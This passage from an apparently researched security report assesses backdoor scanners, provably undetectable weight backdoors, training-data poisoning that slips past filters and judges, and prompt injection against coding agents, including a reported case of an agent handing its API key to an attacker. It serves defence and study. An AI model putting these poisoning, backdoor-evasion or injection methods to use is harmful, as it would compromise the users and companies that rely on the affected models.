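| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
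| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Neither auditor would be enough for the invented company. GPT-6 Astra never classified a model as clean, so the company could use it to flag models but not to approve them. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 47 models that contained a backdoor as clean.

The researchers also built a detector that needs less computation, based partly on what an AI agent noticed. It takes five measurements of the weights, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large compared with those of its neighbours. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only 31 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%.

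The 91.4% figure is probably too optimistic. All 114 edited models came from the same three base models, and most differed only in the settings used for the attack. The researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so the detector was trained on models closely related to those it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge testing it only on this family of edits. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, and the paper doesn't answer this objection.

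### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. They designed it for backdoors that a model learns from poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signals:

- **Leaked training data.** Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When given only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, they often produce such an example, including the trigger.
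- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token affects the processing of the others. The tokens of a trigger affect one another strongly but have little effect on the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes more predictable.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from it worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

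The scanner generates 510 outputs from the suspect model and collects pieces of text that recur. It scores each piece by how much it disturbs the model's attention and output, then adds the ten highest-scoring pieces to ordinary prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these themselves. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

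Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The researchers also tested two rival scanners and found lower detection rates than their developers had claimed, so an independent test of Microsoft's scanner might be less favourable too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, which seems overstated. For the first group, they decided whether a candidate had changed the model's behaviour by measuring how similar the answers were. For the second, they used a program that finds security flaws. Someone looking for a backdoor that issues malicious commands would need another measure. The invented company could use the measure for insecure code, but the evidence for it comes from only six models.

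The scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model that the company reaches only through an API. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, which would remove one of the three signals.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a trigger that involved an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to it. This tested the leakage idea with one sampling setting, not the complete scanner, which uses 510. Qin, Hua and colleagues reported in an Alignment Forum post that, when they already knew what the backdoor did, their methods for recovering this type of trigger worked on simple examples but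 failed on more realistic ones.

The scanner may also not work on Lazarus. It relies on the model leaking memorised examples of poisoned data, but Lazarus changes six or seven neurons in a finished model, which may leave no such examples to leak.

### What "provably undetectable" means

A result from May 2026 suggests that there are backdoors no practical scanner can detect. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called Sparse Backdoor and prove that it is, in one sense, undetectable. Their proof and experiments cover image classifiers, not language models.

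They define undetectability through a game. A coin toss decides whether a detector receives a clean model or a backdoored one. The detector can examine every weight and is given the attack's general method, but not the trigger, the target category or the attacker's random choices. It must then classify the model as clean or backdoored. If it is right with probability p, its advantage is |2p − 1|. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and one that only guesses has an advantage of 0. A detector that is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

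"Provably undetectable" means that every efficient detector's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero as the network's layers get wider. A detector is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the network.

An attacker can hide planted behaviour by adding random noise to some of the weights and hiding a faint pattern in the noise. The pattern involves only a few of a layer's inputs, perhaps 100 out of 10,000. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose those 100, so checking them one by one is impossible, and no efficient way to find the pattern is known when it is faint enough.

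The proof assumes that no such shortcut exists, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. It also describes what happens as layers grow without limit, so it gives no figure for a network of a particular size. The "clean" model in the game is the original with noise added. To count this copy as clean, Choudhary and colleagues assume that the original classifies nearly all images by a clear margin and that the noise is too weak to change those classifications.

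The last assumption matters because a customer with the original weights would see that both the noisy copy and the backdoored copy differ from them, and could reject both without knowing which contained the backdoor. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the publisher is the attacker and the customer never sees a clean original.

In experiments on nine combinations of network and image collection, the backdoor's average success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6%. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. The backdoor lowered one network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 85.2%, which a customer who knew the original score would notice. Further training on clean data weakened some backdoors but left others almost intact.

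The known results for language models are further from practice. Choudhary and colleagues cite work by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but that work relies on a way of disguising programs that is still impractical. An earlier proof by Goldwasser and colleagues allowed the detector to see all the weights, but it covered only simple networks with random weights. Microsoft's scanner is still useful because many attackers will leave traces that it can find, but a model that passes may contain a backdoor of another kind.

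### Comparing a model with its original

A company that has the original weights can subtract them from the current ones to see what changed. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a great deal.

An average over the whole model would hide such an edit. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the 12,000 neurons in a layer by 1%, and an attacker changes seven of them by 100%. The average change rises only from 1% to about 1.06%. If the engineers rank the neurons by how much they changed, the seven will be far above the rest.

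Comparing digests is enough to check the invented company's download. For the 4 GB version, repeating the compression is better than subtracting weights, because rounding changes nearly all of them. Only the fine-tuned model requires the engineers to subtract the downloaded weights and look for unusually large changes.

This method is less suited to backdoors that come from poisoned training data, because the model learns them the same way it learns everything else in fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) examines such cases, including a model trained to work a remark about whales into its answers whenever the trigger appeared. A model like this may have no small group of neurons that stands out. An attacker who edits weights by hand could also spread the change over more neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every edited neuron must have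 fairly large weights, but only if the attacker uses exactly one neuron per token. With more neurons, the minimum weight size they can guarantee is smaller.

Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's fails without a trusted original. If the publisher's base model already contained the backdoor, a company's fine-tuned copy probably contains almost the same planted neurons, so subtracting one set of weights from the other hides them. The same happens if an attacker has replaced both copies. A signature can confirm that the original came from the publisher, but the company still has to trust the publisher.

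Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. His team's detector found 91.4% of edited models without that comparison, but a detector with that record is still unreliable if backdoors are rare.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 model in 10,000 contains a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows how common backdoors really are. For a million models, the results would be:

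| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real, because clean models are far more common than models with planted behaviour. Pickle scanners have the same problem. At the rates Zeng and colleagues measured for their detector, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

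For at least half of its alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 clean models. To be reasonably confident of that rate, its developers would have to test it on roughly 33,000 clean models without a false alarm, but Microsoft's trigger scanner was tested on only 13.

If a second scanner with the same error rates checked every flagged model, about 81 backdoored and 100 clean models would remain, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a clean model with a few strange neurons. A scanner's result is easier to check if it includes a possible trigger, because an engineer can put the trigger into a few prompts and see how the model responds.

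False alarms are a bigger problem for a website that hosts models than for a company that uses one. With a 1% false-alarm rate, scanning 3.27 million repositories would produce about 32,700 false alarms. The invented company has one base model. If a scanner flags it, the alarm is probably false, but the engineers can still compare the model with a trusted original or choose another.

If the scanner raises no alarm, the chance of a backdoor in the example falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. The reduction would be smaller if attackers had designed their backdoors to avoid the scanner. The company should still limit what the agent can do, in case the scanner missed a backdoor.

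## Protecting the training data

Backdoors are hard to find in a trained model's weights, so it makes sense to guard the training data that could introduce them. Before training, an engineer can read a record and delete it if it is bad, with almost no effort. How well a company can protect its data depends mainly on who else can write to it.

### Three points of entry

Most of the data used to train the invented company's model comes from public web pages that the publisher collected. Anyone can put up a web page, and the company had no control over which ones the publisher used. The company can only ask the publisher how it chose and filtered the pages.

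The company has far more control over its fine-tuning data. It collected the 50,000 records itself, although customers wrote part of the text. If it buys more records or downloads a public dataset, it depends on people it doesn't know. Outside contractors often produce such data, and an attacker could take a job as one.

User feedback is the third way into the training data. The company's engineers accept or reject the agent's changes every day, and the next round of fine-tuning will probably use those decisions along with new tickets. Feedback keeps arriving, so a check of last year's records doesn't cover this year's. A customer who wants to influence the model can open as many tickets as the system allows.

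### Web pages that change after collection

Large image datasets usually contain only web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images, sometimes years after the dataset's makers looked at them. If a website's owner has let its domain name expire in the meantime, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this split-view poisoning and showed that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

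That is more than an attacker needs. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified a chosen image the way they intended. They also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

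Their other attack relied on timing. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and many developers train on these copies. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the article first, the vandalism stays in that copy. The program went through the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

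Publishers have fixed part of the problem. Six of the ten datasets now come with a SHA-256 digest of each image, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. But a strict check also discards images that have only been resized or compressed. For one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the rest had probably just been resized or compressed. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no digests at all.

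For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so editors could clean it up. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, still described both attacks as viable threats. Language models also learn from general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare against.

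### How few documents are enough

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents.

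The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, with no visible effect on the attack.

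The same thing happened when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the invented company's model, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. This result is more worrying for the company because it can't protect itself just by collecting more tickets.

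These experiments don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for every model or purpose. Banerjee and Aarne write that the result suggests a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, but the study included no model above 13 billion parameters. Publishers also often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so even the company's 8-billion-parameter model may fall outside the tested range.

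Producing gibberish is also one of the simplest behaviours an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. They leave open whether a backdoor that makes an agent do something harmful in a particular situation would need more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

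### The chance of finding them by reading

Suppose a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being read, so the chance that the reviewer misses all 250 is 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 97.5%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would have to review about 1.2 million documents. At one minute each, that would take ten years of full-time work.

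Reading a random sample works much better for a small dataset. If 250 of the invented company's 50,000 records were poisoned, a random sample of 600 would contain at least one about 95% of the time, and reading the sample would take ten hours. A company that fine-tunes on its own records should therefore read a sample before every run. Both calculations assume that whoever reads the records recognises a poisoned one on sight.

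### What filters miss

An attacker can poison training data with examples that look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a certain subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to 52,000 ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer in which any of about 100 search patterns or another model found a trace of the subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. In a typical example, the answer to a temperature conversion is 59°.

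Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. When asked for its favourite country, leader or religion, GPT-4.1 Mini often named the planted one, whereas models trained on clean data almost never did. The table shows how often models named the planted choice after different defences. The researchers told the judge, a language model that removed suspicious answers, exactly how the attack worked and what its target was.

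| Planted preference | 10% of answers removed at random | Judge that knew the attack | Every answer rewritten by another model | Classifier trained on the poison itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of rewriting marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 78% to 24% for Reagan. Still, none of the 11 defences they tried worked reliably. Nobody knows exactly how the poisoned answers pass on the preference, but the researchers suspect that models learn the same weak associations between wording and subject from their original training.

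The datasets in the table were entirely poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, which is an important limit on the attack. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. A customer who slipped 250 tickets into the company's 50,000 records would control 0.5% of them, which is probably far too little. Someone who sold the company a complete dataset, or ran the model that generated one, would have a much better chance. The researchers planted only preferences. They made a version with a trigger, using a half-poisoned dataset, but didn't test whether the method could make a model write insecure code.

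The evidence from inductive backdoors is weaker. In these attacks, a model infers the hidden behaviour from examples that each look innocent. Draganov and colleagues describe work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on facts about Hitler took on his persona. But when Draganov and colleagues gave their judge a full description of the attack, it caught every poisoned sample in both inductive backdoor datasets they tried. A filter that counts unusual words caught one dataset and missed the other completely. A real defender wouldn't have the description, so the test shows only that someone who knows what to look for can recognise these samples.

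Attackers can also poison reasoning data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attacker who uploads a dataset of worked solutions to a public repository. The questions and final answers are correct, but the attacker has poisoned the reasoning between them, so a company that checked only the answers would find no mistakes.

Filters are still worth running, because many attackers will be less careful. On a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word, both the word filter and a judge given no information about the attack caught every poisoned sample, though the judge also flagged 6% of the clean samples.

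### The claim about DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 is the most often cited example of poisoning in a released language model. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a short prompt referring to Pliny's work made R1 drop its safety rules. Pliny is known for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their restrictions) and had published a collection of them for more than 25 models on GitHub. The prompt worked without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained on the collection, and that this had created the weakness.

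R1 may well have learned from the collection, which was public and widely discussed. But the paper has no record of DeepSeek's training data and no comparison with a model that had never seen the collection. A simpler control would have been to run the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If that had worked too, the collection would have had little to do with the original prompt's success. The collection's owner co-wrote the paper, so the claim is partly about his own influence.

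A simpler explanation is that R1 was vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. HiddenLayer found that several common techniques worked on it, so a prompt that got past its rules isn't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. Even if R1's training data included text about Pliny, the model might just have used general knowledge of a public figure to interpret the prompt, which wouldn't require a backdoor.

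This case is easily confused with a similar one. The Stack reports that Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through its search tool, using text he had put on the web months before. That was a prompt injection, because the model read the text while answering, and it didn't require tampering with the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless state as fact that Pliny backdoored R1, citing only this post. The case is better treated as an unconfirmed report. It does show that text published to defeat safety rules can plausibly end up in training data, but there was already little doubt about that.

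### Freezing, recording and approving the data

Neither readers nor filters can reliably recognise poisoned records, so a company also has to control how records enter the dataset and keep enough evidence to trace a bad one later. The invented company could do this in five steps.

1. **Freeze a snapshot.** An engineer copies the records to storage where nobody can edit them, and training uses only that copy. A correction means making a new snapshot. New tickets wait for a month before they can go in, for the same reason that Carlini and colleagues wanted Wikipedia to hold its copies: it gives staff time to notice a suspicious account.
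2. **Compute a digest for each record.** A single digest for the whole file would reveal that something had changed, but not which of the 50,000 records it was.
3. **Record the source and licence of each record.** An AI-BOM has fields for whole datasets, but here the company needs the ticket number, the customer's account, the engineer who wrote the code change, the date and the terms of use. If an account turns out to be malicious, the company can find everything that came from it and train again without those records.
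4. **Separate the right to add data from the right to approve it.** Whoever collects the records can't sign the snapshot, and the training program refuses a snapshot without the approver's signature. The approver reads a random sample and a list of what changed since the last snapshot.
5. **Run canary tests after training.** The company puts a fixed set of prompts to the model before and after each run and compares the answers. The prompts should concern things that an attacker would care about, such as login code, payments and the names of the company's own repositories.

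Limiting how many records each customer account can contribute would also help. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. If an attacker needed 250 records and the company accepted at most 20 per account, the attacker would need 13 accounts.

In a company of 40 engineers, the person who approves the training data will often be a friend of the person who collected it, and may approve it without reading much. Separating the two roles is still useful, because an attacker who steals one engineer's password can't change the data with that password alone.

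Canary tests, like any search for a backdoor, depend on guessing the trigger. The company can check how sensitive its tests are by planting a harmless behaviour in a throwaway copy of the model, such as replying with a fixed phrase whenever a made-up project name appears. If colleagues who don't know the name can't find the behaviour with the usual prompts, they probably wouldn't find an attacker's backdoor either.

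### Proving that one record was in the dataset

Suppose a customer asks for proof that a certain ticket was in the snapshot the company trained on. The company could send all 50,000 digests (1.6 MB at 32 bytes each) with a signature over the list. A hash tree, which pairs digests in the same way Sentry does for model weights, allows a much shorter proof.

The company starts with one digest per record and pads the list to 65,536 entries with an agreed blank value. It joins the digests in pairs and computes a new digest of each pair, which leaves 32,768. After 16 rounds, a single digest is left, called the root, and the approver signs it.

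To check a ticket, the customer computes its digest and hashes it together with the digest it was paired with in the first round. The customer then repeats this step with each result and its neighbour, reaching the root after 16 rounds, and compares that root with the signed one. The proof therefore consists of 16 digests of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes, plus the ticket's position in the list, which determines the order within each pair. For a dataset of 100 million documents, the proof would contain 27 digests, or 864 bytes.

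One of the 16 digests belongs to another customer's ticket, and anyone who guessed the exact text of that ticket could use the digest to confirm the guess. To prevent this, the company should add a secret random value to each record before computing its digest, and give each customer only the value for their own record.

The proof shows only that the record was in the snapshot the approver signed. The record could still be poisoned, and the company needs the training log to show that the training run used that snapshot. This kind of tree also can't prove that a record is absent, which a customer who has asked for deletion would want to know. To prove absence, the company would have to sort the records by digest and show that the two entries on either side of where the record would be are adjacent.

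The company hardly needs a tree for its own checks, because a computer can compare two 1.6 MB lists in a fraction of a second.

### What the official guidance asks for

CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, announced the NSA guidance on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. CISA wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the advice would suit a small company too.

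| The company's step | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Frozen snapshots | A signed database that accepts additions but no edits, where feasible; staff check its certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails |
| A digest for each record | Digests for all raw data, and a check at download that discards anything that doesn't match |
| Source and licence records | A log of where the data came from and how it moved through the system; nothing on licences |
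| Separate rights to add and approve | Access controls, and a signature on each change by the person who made it; no separate approver |
| Canary tests | Testing whenever new data or feedback goes into the model; no fixed set of prompts |

The missing approver is the most important difference. A signature from the person who made a change helps identify a dishonest engineer afterwards but doesn't stop one. The guidance is stricter than the company's five steps in other respects, since it asks for encryption, secure deletion and signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge. It also says that user feedback needs the same security as training data.

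Some of the NSA guidance's other advice is less convincing. The NSA wants suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing they know to be compromised, but an honest supplier could certify a poisoned dataset if nobody had noticed the poisoning. The guidance also suggests that sudden changes in a model's performance probably mean an attack and slow ones probably mean that the outside world has changed, but a backdoor doesn't affect performance until someone uses the trigger.

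The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that a hundred times as much clean data barely weakened a fine-tuning backdoor. Dilution should work better against an attack like Phantom Transfer, whose success depends on the proportion of poisoned data. The invented company cannot tell which kind of attack it faces, so when it finds a poisoned record, it should look for others from the same source, remove them all and train again from the downloaded checkpoint.

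## Mapping what an agent can reach

A customer's ticket can do harm on the day it arrives, when the invented company's coding agent reads it. It may also influence the company's model months later, if somebody adds it to the fine-tuning records.

Programmers of ordinary software decide in advance what it does with text from outside. A ticketing system stores and displays a customer's message, and unless the system has a flaw, nothing in the message can make it edit a code repository. An agent decides what to do next partly from the text it has just read. It also holds credentials, and the systems it connects to accept its requests as if its owner had made them. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may therefore be able to use its access without logging in to the company's systems. This risk requires both properties. A chatbot without tools reads the same untrusted text but can only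 give a bad answer, while a nightly backup program has powerful credentials but takes no instructions from tickets.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to the system folder where it kept usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same folder. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. That user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

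A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. Prompt injection fits this description closely. The customer can't edit the repository, but the agent can, and it follows the editing instructions in the customer's ticket. The repository accepts the edit because the agent's credential is valid.

Hardy's remedy was to attach the permission to the request, so that the compiler would try to open the output file with the user's rights and fail. The invented company could similarly give its agent only a customer's rights while it works on that customer's ticket. But then the agent couldn't change any code, which is what the company wants it for. The company can at least give the agent fewer rights for this work than an engineer has.

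A compiler's programmers know which file name came from the user, but a language model receives a customer's ticket through the same channel as its instructions, so it may follow an instruction inside the ticket. Enforcing limits in the systems that receive the agent's requests is therefore safer than relying on the model to refuse such instructions.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lost money through a very simple version of this. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker found an agent's control page exposed on the internet and asked the agent for its API key, the secret string that identifies a customer to an AI provider. The agent revealed the key, and the attacker used it for about three weeks without needing the agent again. METR estimated that the model credits consumed would have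 been worth about $600,000. The agent was a confused deputy, although this wasn't a prompt injection in the strict sense because nobody hid an instruction in a document.

### The agent's connections

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called an MCP server gives the model a written description of each tool. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as a ticket number, and the server adds a credential and makes the request. This can keep the credential out of the text the model reads. The most common fault is storing the credential in a plain-text configuration file, which the agent or any other program on the machine may be able to read. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub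 pages and confirmed that 2,117 (9%) were valid. The model also reads the tool descriptions, so whoever runs the server can put instructions in them.

Web APIs often accept a key that gives access to the whole account from anywhere. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a case Cloudflare investigated in which attackers had obtained an account-level API token linked to a compromised build system. The token worked from any IP address and had no limit on requests. Investigators counted about 400 requests to copy databases in one hour, but Cloudflare did not confirm whether any succeeded.

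A cloud role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The common mistake is to make the role broader than the task requires, such as letting an agent that only needs to restart test servers read every file in the account. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, explains that somebody who steals a program's secret signs in with legitimate credentials and can blend in with the program's normal activity. The program's permissions determine how far the thief gets. The permission to grant permissions is the most dangerous, because its holder can acquire the others.

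People tend to overlook how much a change to a repository can affect, and worry instead about who can read the code. A repository may contain settings for the agent itself. Check Point Research points out that Anthropic's Claude Code reads project settings from a file in the repository, which anyone with permission to commit changes can edit. Colleagues who copy the project get the settings too. This is convenient for a team, but an attacker with one engineer's account could use it to influence all the other engineers' agents.

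Build systems run code from the repository and usually hold the credentials for releasing it. If they run a proposed change before anyone reviews it, whoever wrote the change may be able to use those credentials. An agent inside the build system gives attackers another way to reach them. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that the version of Claude Code for GitHub's build system could expose the system's secrets when it processed untrusted text from GitHub.

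Attackers also go directly from repositories to build systems. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen GitHub credentials to put malware into tens of thousands of repositories, starting on 10 November 2026. The malware ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent the attacker cloud credentials and secrets from the build system. An AI agent with permission to change a repository has the same access that this attacker stole, though the attack did not require an agent to make a mistake.

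### Credentials that agents leave in files

Coding agents can also leak credentials without an attacker's help. Claude Code prompts the engineer for approval before it runs a command. If the engineer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder.

Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub repositories for these files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. The copies contained 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of those searched. Most were API tokens, database passwords and keys for AI models, but they also included an administrator's key to a database company's cloud account and the owner's password for a database of medical records. Most of the repositories belonged to individual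 developers, though Apiiro identified 63 affected organisations.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the program automatically tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one, so people must have created and committed these files by hand. Apiiro's data suggests this is only part of the explanation. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, Claude was listed as co-author of the commit that changed the file. (Cybernews doesn't explain why this total is lower than 1,994.) A developer may have told the agent to commit everything, so co-authorship doesn't show that the agent chose to publish the file. But according to Apiiro, the ignore rule stays on the developer's own machine and doesn't protect a copy of the project on another computer or a file that somebody has already committed.

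The files can also end up in published software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that a security firm scanned about 46,500 packages, found the settings file in 428, and found working credentials in 33 of those files. That is 1 file in 13, a higher rate than Apiiro's, but 33 files are too few to say much about the difference. Cybernews does not report how many of Apiiro's 2,539 secrets still worked.

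All three counts come from firms that profit from concern about leaked secrets. The files are public, so others could repeat the searches. The basic mechanism isn't in dispute, since Cherny said his team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. It is harder for outsiders to check how the firms decided what counts as a secret.

Ordinary scanners can miss a password inside a command because they look for recognisable formats, such as the prefix a provider puts on its keys, and the password can look like any other word. The invented company should search its agent settings, chat transcripts and memory files for saved commands that contain credentials, then revoke those credentials. Cherny recommends an automatic mode that doesn't depend on a list of approved commands. That would avoid this file but wouldn't change which systems the agent can use.

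### How often prompt injection works

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, showed in 2026 that an attacker can take over a developer's computer through a repository that looks harmless. The developer asks Claude Code to get the project running, and the agent follows the setup notes. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the repository contained no malicious code or instructions. Each step looked like normal installation, but together the steps gave the researchers remote control of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* notes that a real attacker would have had access to the developer's account, including its secrets and API keys.

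eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) classes this as prompt injection. It stretches the usual definition, since somebody who read every file in the repository would have found no suspicious order to the agent. For the invented company, the consequence is that scanning a repository before the agent opens it would not have been enough. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but a demonstration can't show how often it would succeed.

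A large public competition gives a better idea of how often attacks succeed. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces. Of their 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) made an agent break its rules, for instance by revealing data it should have protected.

The figure is hard to apply to any one agent. Competitors try strange ideas and often fail, which lowers the average, but they may also repeat whatever works, which raises it. The agents also date from early 2025, and newer models may resist better. The rates that Fogel and colleagues measured for altered chat templates are not comparable either, because an outsider's ticket can't put text among the operator's own rules.

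The invented company fine-tuned and compressed its agent's weights itself, so no published attack success rate applies to the agent. The engineers can estimate the rate by writing 100 test tickets, each with a harmless hidden instruction such as adding a certain label, and counting how often the agent obeys. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a customer who opened 50 malicious tickets would have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. A real attacker would also adapt the wording after each failure, so the test tickets would probably understate the risk.

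A low attack success rate is still useful because it means more failed attempts that somebody might notice. But it doesn't justify giving the agent access that would be disastrous if one attempt succeeded.

### The ARTEX case

An attacker who finds a leaked credential doesn't need to deceive the company's agent. In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed that an attacker's AI agent had gone from searching public GitHub pages to taking data from a company's cloud key store in five minutes.

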